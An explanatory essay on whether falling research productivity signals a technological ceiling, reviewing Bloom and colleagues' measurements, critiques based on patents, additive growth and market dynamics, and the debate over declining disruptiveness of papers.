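# Declining research productivity as evidence about a technological ceiling

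## What is a technological ceiling, and why would research productivity reveal one?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that research effort in the United States has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. Productivity growth held roughly steady or slowed over the same decades, so each unit of research effort now yields a much smaller percentage improvement in productivity than it once did.

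Many people conclude from declining research productivity that the world is running out of discoveries. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay that disputes this conclusion, calls it the most widely endorsed explanation of slow productivity growth and says that its extreme form predicts the end of progress. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) uses the same reasoning to try to explain why astronomers see no trace of other civilisations. It proposes that their technology may be fairly mundane because technology has fundamental limits, and cites the flattening growth of the "Top 500" list of supercomputers as a hint that human technology is already slowing. It adds that a limit would arrive eventually even if the present slowdown is temporary. This claim does not depend on the supercomputer evidence and needs a separate argument.

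### What counts as a ceiling

Let A be the level of technology on some scale. A technological ceiling, written Ā, is a level above which no amount of research could raise A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to design their successors, Ord (2026) draws such a ceiling as a horizontal line that the curve of capability over time cannot cross.

A claim that technology has a ceiling is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, because the same technology can have a maximum on one scale and none on another. For example, engineers can describe a machine's reliability by the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed 100 percent, or by the average time between failures, which has no maximum. Ord points out that when the success rate reaches 100 percent, the time between failures becomes infinite.

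Much of the confusion about technological ceilings comes from mixing up limits of different scope. The narrowest is a limit on one device. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports figures by the economist William Nordhaus showing that an electric filament bulb gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and about 14 by 1990. Compact fluorescent lamps, which make light in a different way, gave 68 in 1992. A forecast for lighting based only on the filament bulb would have been far too low.

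A limit on a function, such as lighting, applies to every device that performs it. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculated that no light source that people perceive as white can exceed 250 to 370 lumens per watt, however efficiently it generates photons. The exact limit depends mainly on how much of the spectrum the light must include to pass as white. The fluorescent lamp of 1992 therefore had room for roughly a fourfold or fivefold improvement, and no future invention will change that figure much. The speed of light limits transport, and *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) treats it as an absolute ceiling on how fast a civilisation can expand to gather resources. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, lists several limits on computation, including the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information.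 Some standard algorithms have also reached a limit, since their running time already grows as slowly with the size of the problem as theory permits.

A limit on all capabilities together is a much stronger claim, because it requires that improvement stop within every line of technology and that no new lines worth having remain. When lamps reach their maximum, researchers can move to batteries or vaccines, and the economy can keep improving through products that did not exist before. Bloom and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Steam power gave way to electric power, then came the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing, and each line may reach its own limit while new ones keep appearing. They therefore measure research productivity for the whole economy as well as for single technologies.

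Other limits slow technological progress without capping the level it can reach. Ord thinks each cycle of improvement probably has a minimum length. For example, designing a successor to the machines that print the finest computer chips takes decades, and some of that time may be unavoidable. If each cycle then adds a fixed percentage, technology settles into steady exponential growth and never flattens. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes a related limit, which he calls weak links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert, and that slower step limits the pace of progress until someone automates it.

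### What economists measure

Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure their effects. For the economy as a whole, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If output grows by 3 percent in a year and additional workers and machines account for 1 point of that, TFP has grown by 2 percent. For a single technology, the measure can be more concrete, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a field of maize.

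Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. They call these effective researchers and write the number as S. Dividing by the wage removes the effect of rising salaries, so if spending and the wage both double, S does not change.

Research productivity is the proportional improvement in technology divided by the number of effective researchers. If a country spends $10 billion a year on research and a skilled worker earns $100,000, it has 100,000 effective researchers. Suppose its total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 2 percent a year. If two generations later the country pays for 2 million effective researchers and TFP still grows by 2 percent a year, its research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of what it was.

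An idea production function is an equation that turns research effort, and often the present level of technology, into a rate of improvement. In its simplest version, which many growth models use, the growth rate of technology, A, equals a constant multiplied by research effort, S. A fixed number of researchers then sustains a fixed percentage growth forever, and more researchers mean faster growth. A 23-fold rise in effort would therefore have turned growth of 2 percent a year into 46 percent. Growth did not rise that much, so the supposed constant must have fallen.

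### From falling returns to a ceiling

If a ceiling exists, research productivity must eventually fall to zero. Suppose the ceiling, Ā, is eight times the present level of technology. Technology can then double only three more times, which takes a little over a century at 2 percent growth a year. After that, growth is zero no matter how many researchers a society employs, and so is research productivity, which is growth divided by the number of researchers.

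Falling research productivity does not imply a ceiling. Suppose a fixed team of 100 researchers adds one unit a year to a technology that starts at level 100. They improve it by 1 percent in the first year, but by only half a percent a year once it reaches level 200, so their research productivity has halved. It keeps falling towards zero even though the technology improves without limit. If the technology instead had a ceiling at 1,000, and nothing slowed the team before then, both its level and the team's research productivity would be the same as in the first case for 900 years.

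Part of the trouble is that research productivity is defined by percentage growth, so a steady flow of equal absolute gains appears as a decline. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That question matters for living standards, but it differs from whether discoveries will run out. Ord notes that in the standard models, diminishing returns alone never stop A from rising. He also warns against reading much into this, because it follows from the simple formula economists chose, and slightly more flexible equations easily produce ceilings.

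### Completion, maturity and distance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. On this view, funding and luck may change the order of discovery but not the final set of capabilities, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even neglected technologies easy. A civilisation that has obtained all or nearly all of these capabilities has reached what Bostrom later called technological maturity.

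Bostrom stresses that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with indefinitely long effort, or people might never develop it although they could. In the first case, the ceiling on what research can achieve would be lower than the limits set by physics. Even if the conjecture is true, technology might never reach maturity. If there were infinitely many possible capabilities, research could eventually reach each one without ever having reached them all.

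Even if technology can reach maturity, that doesn't tell us how far away maturity is. Bostrom thinks a permanent plateau near the present level is implausible. If the remaining difficulty is a long series of individually feasible steps, he thinks it shows only that progress will take a long time. To stop progress altogether, the difficulty would have to be impossible to divide into smaller steps, as with an enormously complex machine that tolerates no errors and whose parts engineers cannot test separately. It would also have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

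This is a strong reply to "never", but it sets timescales aside, as Bostrom says he does. Even without a ceiling, "a long time" could mean about 100,000 years, which is how long the team that adds one unit a year would need to improve its technology a thousandfold. To every generation alive in the meantime, progress would look much like a plateau.

Conversely, some ceilings certainly exist but hardly matter yet. *GATE* caps the computation that the Earth could sustain at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. The figure assumes the best efficiency theoretically attainable with the type of transistor circuit in present chips, and a power supply equal to 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. *GATE* puts one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, at about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so the cap corresponds to about seven million billion such chips. Estimates of this sort start from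 physical law and need no data on research. Bostrom calls the general method theoretical applied science, a term he takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, and considers it arguably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is feasible. Research productivity mainly indicates how much research the next advances will take.

### Three explanations of the fall

One explanation for declining research productivity is that only a limited amount of useful discovery is possible, and past research has used up much of it. In a VoxEU column, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compare this to oil. They write that optimists and pessimists both picture a fixed quantity in the ground and disagree about how much is left. They find this debate unhelpful. Geologists repeatedly forecast a peak in oil production and were surprised by deep-sea and shale deposits,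 which had always been there but cost more to extract.

That points to a second explanation, rising search costs. A search cost is the effort needed to find the next useful idea, however many remain. It can rise because people find the easy ideas first and leave the harder ones, which economists call fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), regard this as the most obvious explanation of the decline. Karnofsky, in *Why It Matters If "Ideas Get Harder to Find"*, prefers the word mining, and argues that the difficulty grows naturally, not because the culture has become worse at research.

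New ideas can also take more effort to find because of the researchers' own limits. The burden of knowledge is the hypothesis that as knowledge accumulates, researchers must train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams before they can add anything. The VoxEU column gives this as one reason why the effort rises. An AI system might not need twenty-five years of education, in which case it would escape much of this burden, though it would still face ideas that are hard for anybody.

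The third explanation is that researchers find ideas about as readily as before, but either the measurements are flawed or markets are failing to put the ideas to use. TFP and crop yields reflect a discovery only after it has spread. In the Asterisk essay's example, a laboratory breeds better and better seeds, but farmers do not buy them because they have not heard of them or do not want the risk. Yields stagnate, so measured research productivity falls. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input had increased. The average firm's growth, after accounting for its patents, had declined. Patents are a rough count of ideas, but this result is hard to reconcile with the view that only discovery has slowed.

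Several of these explanations can be true at once. *Below the Surface* (2026) attributes the slowdown in computer chips both to the exponentially rising cost of production technology and to the approach of atomic dimensions, where electrons leak through barriers that are too thin. Both causes lower research productivity, but only the second is a limit, and it applies to one kind of device. Because research productivity is a ratio, the effects of separate causes multiply. If it fell twentyfold, and weaker markets and longer training each halved it, harder ideas or a shrinking stock would have to explain the remaining fivefold fall.

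## How far has research productivity fallen?

Bloom and colleagues have made the most extensive measurements. They tested the assumption in many growth models that research productivity is constant. If it is, growth divided by the number of effective researchers should be about the same in every decade.

For each technology, they choose a measure of progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and calculate its percentage growth. They then divide total research spending on that technology by a wage, the average income of American men with college degrees, to get the number of effective researchers.

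Correcting research spending only for inflation would bias the test. Salaries rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so research productivity would seem to fall even if it were constant. Dividing spending by wages avoids this bias and also partly corrects for talent. If the most talented people enter research first, later recruits should earn less and therefore count for less.

Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with research effort raised to the power of three quarters, so that doubling the number of researchers increases useful effort by only 68 percent. For the US economy as a whole, this slows the measured decline in research productivity from 5.3 to 4.1 percent a year.

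### The whole economy, and why it was not enough

For the whole economy, progress is measured by TFP growth. Research effort is calculated from national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. In the 2017 working paper's estimates, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort, since TFP growth dropped by less than half.

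At this rate research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. But research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research effort increased.

Economists had known of this pattern since the 1990s, and some had a good explanation for it. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and improve every product by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles and the range of products doubles with it, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year, so total effort has doubled and growth has not changed, even though no team has become less productive. National figures can't distinguish this from a real decline in productivity, so Bloom and colleagues also followed individual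 products over several decades.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is roughly 35 percent a year when compounded continuously. Between 1971 and 2014 this rate held roughly steady while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version of their paper published in 2020.

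The measured fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues cover 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and use patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. Their narrowest count for the whole industry gives an 8-fold fall and their broadest a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. They acknowledge a more serious risk that records of early research are incomplete, which would make research effort in the 1970s look too small and the later increase too large. To reduce this error, they included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

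*Eroom's law strikes again* argues that Bloom and colleagues chose the wrong measure of progress, because users care about computing power, not transistors. Processor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, then by 23 percent a year until 2011, and by only 9 percent a year from 2011 to 2014. On this measure, the inflation-adjusted research cost of each doubling rose by about 18 percent a year. Part of that increase comes from rising salaries, which Bloom and colleagues adjust for. Even so, the decline in research productivity is steeper than they found, because performance growth slowed while research effort rose.

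Progress in crops is measured by yield per acre on American farms, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015 for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. From 1969 to 2009, the effective number of researchers working on better corn seed rose 23-fold. Growth in corn yields slowed by more than half over the same period, so research productivity fell 52-fold. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, the fall is only 12-fold, because that research expanded more slowly.

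For cotton, whether research productivity rose or fell depends on which research is counted. It fell by 3.4 percent a year if only seed research is counted, but rose by 1.3 percent a year if crop protection research is included. The growth rate of cotton yields nearly tripled over the period, which more than offset the 1.7-fold increase in the broader measure of research effort but not the nearly 11-fold increase in the narrower one.

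Medicine needs a different measure because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. For individual diseases, Bloom and colleagues therefore count the years of life saved by falling death rates, and they measure research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell 4.8-fold measured by clinical trials but only 1.2-fold measured by publications. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, it fell 25-fold measured by trials and 5-fold measured by publications.

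Research productivity for cancer fell over the long run, but it first rose substantially from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. Research in a field can evidently get easier before it gets harder, perhaps because early work produces tools and knowledge that later work uses.

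The number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2014, while research effort rose 9-fold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but a run of approvals in the following years cut the total decline to 5-fold.

To test whether chips, crops and drugs are unusual cases, Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded US companies that reported research spending after 1980. They measured progress as growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell by an average of 11.1 percent a year. Firms varied widely. In a larger group with data for two decades, 22 percent of firms became more productive at research, and only 3 percent stayed roughly constant.

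This evidence is broader than the case studies but weaker. A firm's sales can grow because of advertising or a competitor's failure, and percentage growth tends to slow as a company matures. Bloom and colleagues also excluded decades in which a firm shrank from their main sample, reasoning that innovation does not cause shrinkage. When they restored those decades and set any growth below 1 percent to 1 percent, research productivity still fell by an average of 10.3 percent a year, so the exclusion does not explain the result.

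### Why chips have a fast fall but a low β

Some technologies improve much faster than others, so a rate of decline in research productivity doesn't show how hard each improvement has become. The diminishing-returns parameter, β, adjusts for this. It is the percentage by which research productivity falls when the technology improves by 1 percent. The table gives the main results of the 2017 paper. It has no β for medicine because the paper measures medical progress in lives or drugs instead of percentage growth.

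| Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life in years | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Soybean yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Wheat yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
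| Cotton yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

The annual fall in research productivity equals β multiplied by the growth rate of the technology. Chips improved by 35 percent a year with a β of 0.2, so research productivity fell by 7 percent a year. TFP grew by only about 1.5 percent a year, but its β was 3.4, so research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. Research productivity thus fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though each improvement in chips made the next one only slightly harder. Doubling the number of transistors on a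 chip lowers research productivity by about 13 percent, compared with about 90 percent for doubling TFP.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the fast fall in research productivity for chips to the rapid growth of chip research. Nearly every industry uses computers, so demand for better chips was strong enough to justify ever more spending, which pushed the technology far into diminishing returns. Their figures don't quite support their claim that research grew faster in chips than anywhere else in the economy, since effort on corn and soybean seed grew by nearly 8 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent for chips. The results differed more than the growth in effort did, with corn yields only about doubling while the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of about three million.

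A rapid decline in research productivity is weak evidence that a technology is close to a limit, because it can equally mean that people are investing heavily in a technology that still responds well to research. If the technology were close to a limit, progress would slow despite rising effort, and the estimate of β would increase over time.

β depends on the scale of measurement, which weakens comparisons between technologies. Suppose a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count. Usefulness then grows by 17.5 percent a year instead of 35, and β doubles to 0.4, although research productivity falls at the same annual rate. For β to reach the economy-wide figure of 3.4, the usefulness of chips would have to have grown by only 2 percent a year. It is therefore fairly safe to rank chips below the whole economy, but the exact ratio between the two β values means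 little.

### Other countries

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same method to firms in Germany and China. The German data come from a survey of 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, many of them small, although only 1,121 had long enough records for the calculation based on sales. Research productivity fell by 2.4 to 7.8 percent a year, depending on the measure of firm growth, with an average of 5.2 percent, almost the same as for the US economy.

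Among companies listed on the Chinese stock market between 2001 and 2019, research productivity fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year, a rate that would halve it about every three years. A shrinking stock of discoveries can't explain the difference between the Chinese and German declines, because firms in both countries draw on largely the same world science. Research effort differed most, growing by more than 20 percent a year in the Chinese firms and by less than 5 percent in the German ones. The Chinese decline slowed to 7.3 percent a year between the first and second halves of the 2010s.

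In a later essay for the OECD, Boeing and Hünermund describe two limits of firm-level measurements. A company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, which makes research look more productive than it is for the economy as a whole. It can also benefit from discoveries made elsewhere without paying for them. If such spillovers weakened over the period, research productivity would fall even if each firm's laboratory worked as well as before.

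In Japanese manufacturing, unlike in the United States, nearly all of the fall in research productivity came from slower growth. Miyagawa reports in *Declining R&D efficiency* that annual TFP growth dropped from 1.80 percent in 2000–2010 to 0.85 percent in 2010–2018, while effective research rose by only about 5 percent. Research productivity therefore fell by more than half. Anything else that slowed Japanese manufacturing in those years would also appear in the figures as a decline in research productivity, and Miyagawa notes that TFP also depends on workers' skills and on how companies organise themselves.

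The Japanese result also depends on the period studied. In an earlier study covering 1995 to 2015, Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that research productivity fell more slowly in Japanese manufacturing than in manufacturing in other advanced countries, although it fell drastically in Japanese information services. The Japanese summary of that study, *研究開発の効率性は低下しているか?* ("Is the efficiency of research and development falling?"), concludes that there was no evidence of a marked decline in Japan.

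### Percentages or absolute gains?

Constant absolute gains look like a decline when measured in percentages. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, compares this to dividing a company's percentage growth in sales by the size of its sales team. If staff and sales both double every year, the team appears to become half as productive each year, even though each employee sells as much as before.

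Alexey Guzey and coauthors pressed this objection in 2021. According to Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), they showed that the conclusion of Bloom and colleagues is sensitive to the choice of productivity measure, and that many series do not appear to grow exponentially. Moore's law is the most striking example of this sensitivity to the measure. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors added to a chip each year rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, so transistors added per researcher increased more than 100,000-fold. If productivity is instead measured as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by research effort, it fell 18-fold over the same period.

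The reply is that percentages are the right unit for Bloom and colleagues' question of whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The models under test predict that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, and an increase in transistors per researcher does not make that prediction true. *Draft for comment* explains that "research productivity" began as a label for one term in an equation, the number that turns research effort into percentage growth.

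This defends the calculation but doesn't explain why anyone should expect exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the paper, asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" One possible answer is that a percentage reflects how much an improvement matters to the people who receive it. An extra 1,000 transistors would have been a large advance in 1971, when chips had a few thousand, but nobody would notice them on a chip with billions.

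Measuring progress in absolute instead of proportional terms reverses some of the results, but not most of them. Absolute progress per researcher equals research productivity multiplied by the current level of technology, so it rises when technology improves by a larger factor than research productivity falls. This happens when β is below 1, which is true of chips (β = 0.2) but not of the US economy, corn, soybeans or wheat. Corn yields, for example, only about doubled while research productivity fell 52-fold. The medical results are already in absolute units, either years of life or numbers of drugs, and most of them still show a decline.

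Philippon argues that TFP grows by a constant amount each year. If its 1947 level in the United States is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was growth of 2.5 percent at the start but only about 1 percent after 60 years, because the same amount was added to a larger total. To test this, he fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data up to 1983 and used them to predict TFP through 2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential curve ended far too high.

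*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) extends the US data to 2022 and compares the additive and exponential models by the accuracy of their ten-year forecasts. By the end of the period, the probability of the additive model is close to 1, even if one starts out strongly favouring exponential growth. The data cover TFP growth but not research effort, so they are not enough to calculate research productivity. But if TFP grows by constant increments, its growth rate falls by about 6 percent between 2015 and 2022, and research productivity would have fallen by that much even if the number of researchers had stopped rising in 2015.

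If productivity growth is additive, the slowdown is less alarming, because productivity is still rising by as much as it did before. Philippon's model also has no ceiling. Income per person keeps rising by ever larger amounts, because higher productivity encourages investment in machines and buildings, although the percentage growth of income tends towards zero.

Researchers have become less productive even when TFP growth is measured in absolute increments rather than percentages. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, research productivity in the US economy, measured as percentage TFP growth per researcher, fell 8-fold. On Philippon's linear trend, TFP rose about 1.7-fold over that time, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell nearly 5-fold, because many more people were working to produce increments of the same size.

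To avoid this conclusion, one has to question the count of researchers. Jones and colleagues suggest that a researcher's absolute contribution does not depend on the level of technology, which corresponds to a β of 1 instead of 3.4. If increments are also constant, the true amount of innovative effort must have hardly grown. They point out that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity, and that records from before the Second World War are usually missing. The figures would omit mechanics and factory managers who improved their own machines in the 1930s, for example, but include their successors in company laboratories. To cancel a 23-fold increase, the unrecorded effort of the 1930s must have been at least 22 times the recorded effort.

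## Are ideas harder to find, or are the measures misleading?

The measurements by Bloom and colleagues do not show what caused the fall in research productivity. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel every year but accelerates no faster. The engine may be wearing out or the car may be climbing a hill, and the driver can't tell which from fuel and speed readings alone.

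Suppose measured productivity grows by σ percent whenever the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Measured research productivity is then σ times the true rate at which researchers add to the stock. If σ drops from 1 to one third, measured research productivity falls by two thirds, even though researchers find ideas as easily as before. Bloom and colleagues assume that σ is constant, so the full effect of any fall in σ shows up in their estimate of β. Testing that assumption requires a separate count of ideas.

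### Patents in place of growth

Fort and colleagues used patents for that count, linking US patents to Census Bureau records of private-sector firms from 1977 to 2021. Earlier studies relied mostly on data from manufacturers or listed companies, which produce a shrinking share of American inventions. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.

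The same puzzle appears in these records. Inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripled while sales per worker kept growing at about the same rate, so growth per research dollar fell by about two-thirds. Fort and colleagues then looked separately at the step from research to patents and the step from patents to growth.

In the first step they found no general decline in patents per research dollar. The ratio rose to about 1.5 times its initial level among firms in the government's research surveys, but ended slightly below its initial level among listed companies. A study confined to listed companies would therefore have found a decline.

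An average can rise even if additional spending achieves little, so Fort and colleagues also estimated an elasticity, the percentage increase in a firm's patents that accompanies a 1 percent increase in its research spending. They compared each firm with itself over time so that permanently inventive firms would not distort the result. The elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s, which means that a firm that spent 10 percent more obtained about 2.5 percent more patents in the first period and nearly 5 percent more in the second. When they replaced research spending with the payroll of laboratories, of professional and management offices, or of the whole firm, the elasticity was generally flat or rising.

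Their remaining test is for a decline that all firms share and that research spending does not explain. Only two of the 18 versions show a statistically significant long-run decline, but one of them is the most direct comparison, granted patents against research spending. In that version, patenting grew much more slowly than spending and the rising elasticity would predict, so the shared decline offset part of the gain from the higher elasticity.

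The second step, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patenting firms had in common, after allowing for their own patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell. Fort and colleagues conclude that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find.

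Their measure of growth may miss some benefits of research because it covers sales by firms' American establishments. Many US companies now design products at home and manufacture them abroad, so part of the return on these companies' research would appear in other countries' figures.

### Is a patent a constant unit of discovery?

This conclusion assumes that a patent represented about as much discovery in 2016 as in 1977. If companies began to file three narrow patents on an invention that one patent would once have covered, patents per dollar would triple without any additional discovery. Companies also keep some inventions secret, which lowers the count, and file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors.

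Fort and colleagues include a separate term for each five-year period to account for changes in patent law or patent office practice. This keeps changes that affect all firms alike out of the elasticity, but it does not correct the simple ratio of patents to dollars.

They also argue that if patents had come to represent less invention, their link with growth should have weakened, and it didn't. That is good evidence against a surge of worthless patents from some firms, but it can't rule out patent inflation that affects all firms equally. Suppose every firm's patent stock grows 2 points a year faster because firms file more patents per invention. The regression's term for the period absorbs those 2 points, and the estimated link with growth stays the same. The link is also only a correlation, since a company with rising sales can afford more patent lawyers.

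Fort and colleagues allow for differences in patent quality by counting breakthrough patents, using a measure that Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy published in 2021. A patent scores highly if its text differs from the texts of patents from the previous five years and resembles those from the next five. Asterisk lists the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen foods among the inventions that scored in the top 5 percent.

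Breakthroughs per research dollar rose steeply during the boom in personal computers and the internet, then fell, but ended above where they started. The measure can therefore detect a burst of influential invention. It is less suited to comparing typical patents from 1980 and 2010, because it removes each year's average score before ranking patents. This keeps a general change in wording from making one year look especially inventive, but it would also hide a real decline that affected all patents equally.

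The breakthrough measure doesn't fully correct for patent inflation either. It counts patents that score above a fixed cutoff, so if every invention produced three patents with similar scores instead of one, the number of breakthroughs would triple too. A high score also shows only that later patents used similar language, not how much the invention improved anyone's life.

Even if patents count ideas perfectly, patents per dollar can rise while proportional research productivity falls. Suppose the stock of patents tripled while patents per dollar rose by half. Each dollar would then add half as large a percentage to the stock as before. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticities do not guarantee faster growth of the stock, although they report that its aggregate growth rate did rise. Because research spending tripled, that rate would also have had to triple to keep proportional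 productivity constant. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that a research dollar produces fewer patents, but weaker evidence against the claim that exponential growth requires ever more research.

### How markets can slow growth without slowing discovery

An economy's productivity is an average of its firms' productivity, weighted by market share. If two firms of equal size have productivity of 100 and 200, the average is 150. If the more productive firm's share then rises from 50 to 60 percent, the average rises to 160 without any new ideas. If customers stop moving to that firm, this source of growth disappears even though both firms innovate as before.

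An essay in Asterisk cites work by Decker and coauthors which found that the average US firm's productivity grew about as fast as in earlier decades, but less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates, whom the essay also cites, attribute most of the loss of business dynamism to lagging firms catching up with leaders more slowly. This may be because knowledge spreads less from leaders to followers, or because of regulation or large companies' power to keep competitors out.

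Fort and colleagues suggest that weaker spillovers could explain the decline in growth shared by patenting firms. They note that companies with more than 10,000 employees produced about 70 percent of breakthroughs at the start of the study period, 59 percent in the 1990s and about 70 percent at the end. Large companies may be keeping others from using their inventions, but the figures don't establish this. The estimated decline also reflects every other influence common to patenting firms, such as recessions.

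New products may also be making old ones obsolete sooner. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) examined American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found sharp rises in the returns to research, technological rivalry and the rate at which innovations become obsolete. A company can then earn a large return from an invention that mostly replaces a rival's recent one, while the economy gains only the new invention's improvement over the old one.

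The market account fits the figures for sales and national productivity much better than the technical ones. The number of transistors on a chip does not depend on which manufacturer has the largest market share, yet chip research also became far less productive. The national figures began falling decades before the loss of dynamism that Akcigit and Ates describe. Weak markets could explain much of the recent slowdown in growth, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

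### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Patents miss most basic science, so researchers often measure it with citations instead. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) identify at least five measures of research productivity and point out that these measures do not move together. For instance, the number of papers can rise while measures of novelty stay flat.

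The best-known evidence of a decline in novelty is a study that Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published in *Nature* in 2023. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that papers had become much less disruptive since 1945, and patents since 1980. They count a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it builds on, as though it had made that work unnecessary.

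They measured this with the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. For each paper, the index uses later publications from a fixed period, usually five years:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later publications that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, the score is (10 − 4) / (10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3.

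If the database records no references for a paper, it cannot count later citations to them, so B and R are zero and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the study's main analysis included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score, which a software fault had left out of its histograms. They checked the original documents of 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

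Such errors became rarer as record-keeping improved, which made average disruptiveness appear to fall. When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' data were poor. Part of the critique used SciSciNet, a free database, instead of Web of Science, which the original study used for papers. A fifth of the SciSciNet sample that they could check was not research, and included editorials, book reviews and Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics had examined, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, and 45 of those had correctly recorded references there.

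Park and colleagues then applied the critics' statistical model to the original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that 0.082 is about the difference between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. This comparison may make the decline look important, but it also raises doubts about the index, because average and Nobel-winning papers have nearly the same score on a scale from −1 to 1.

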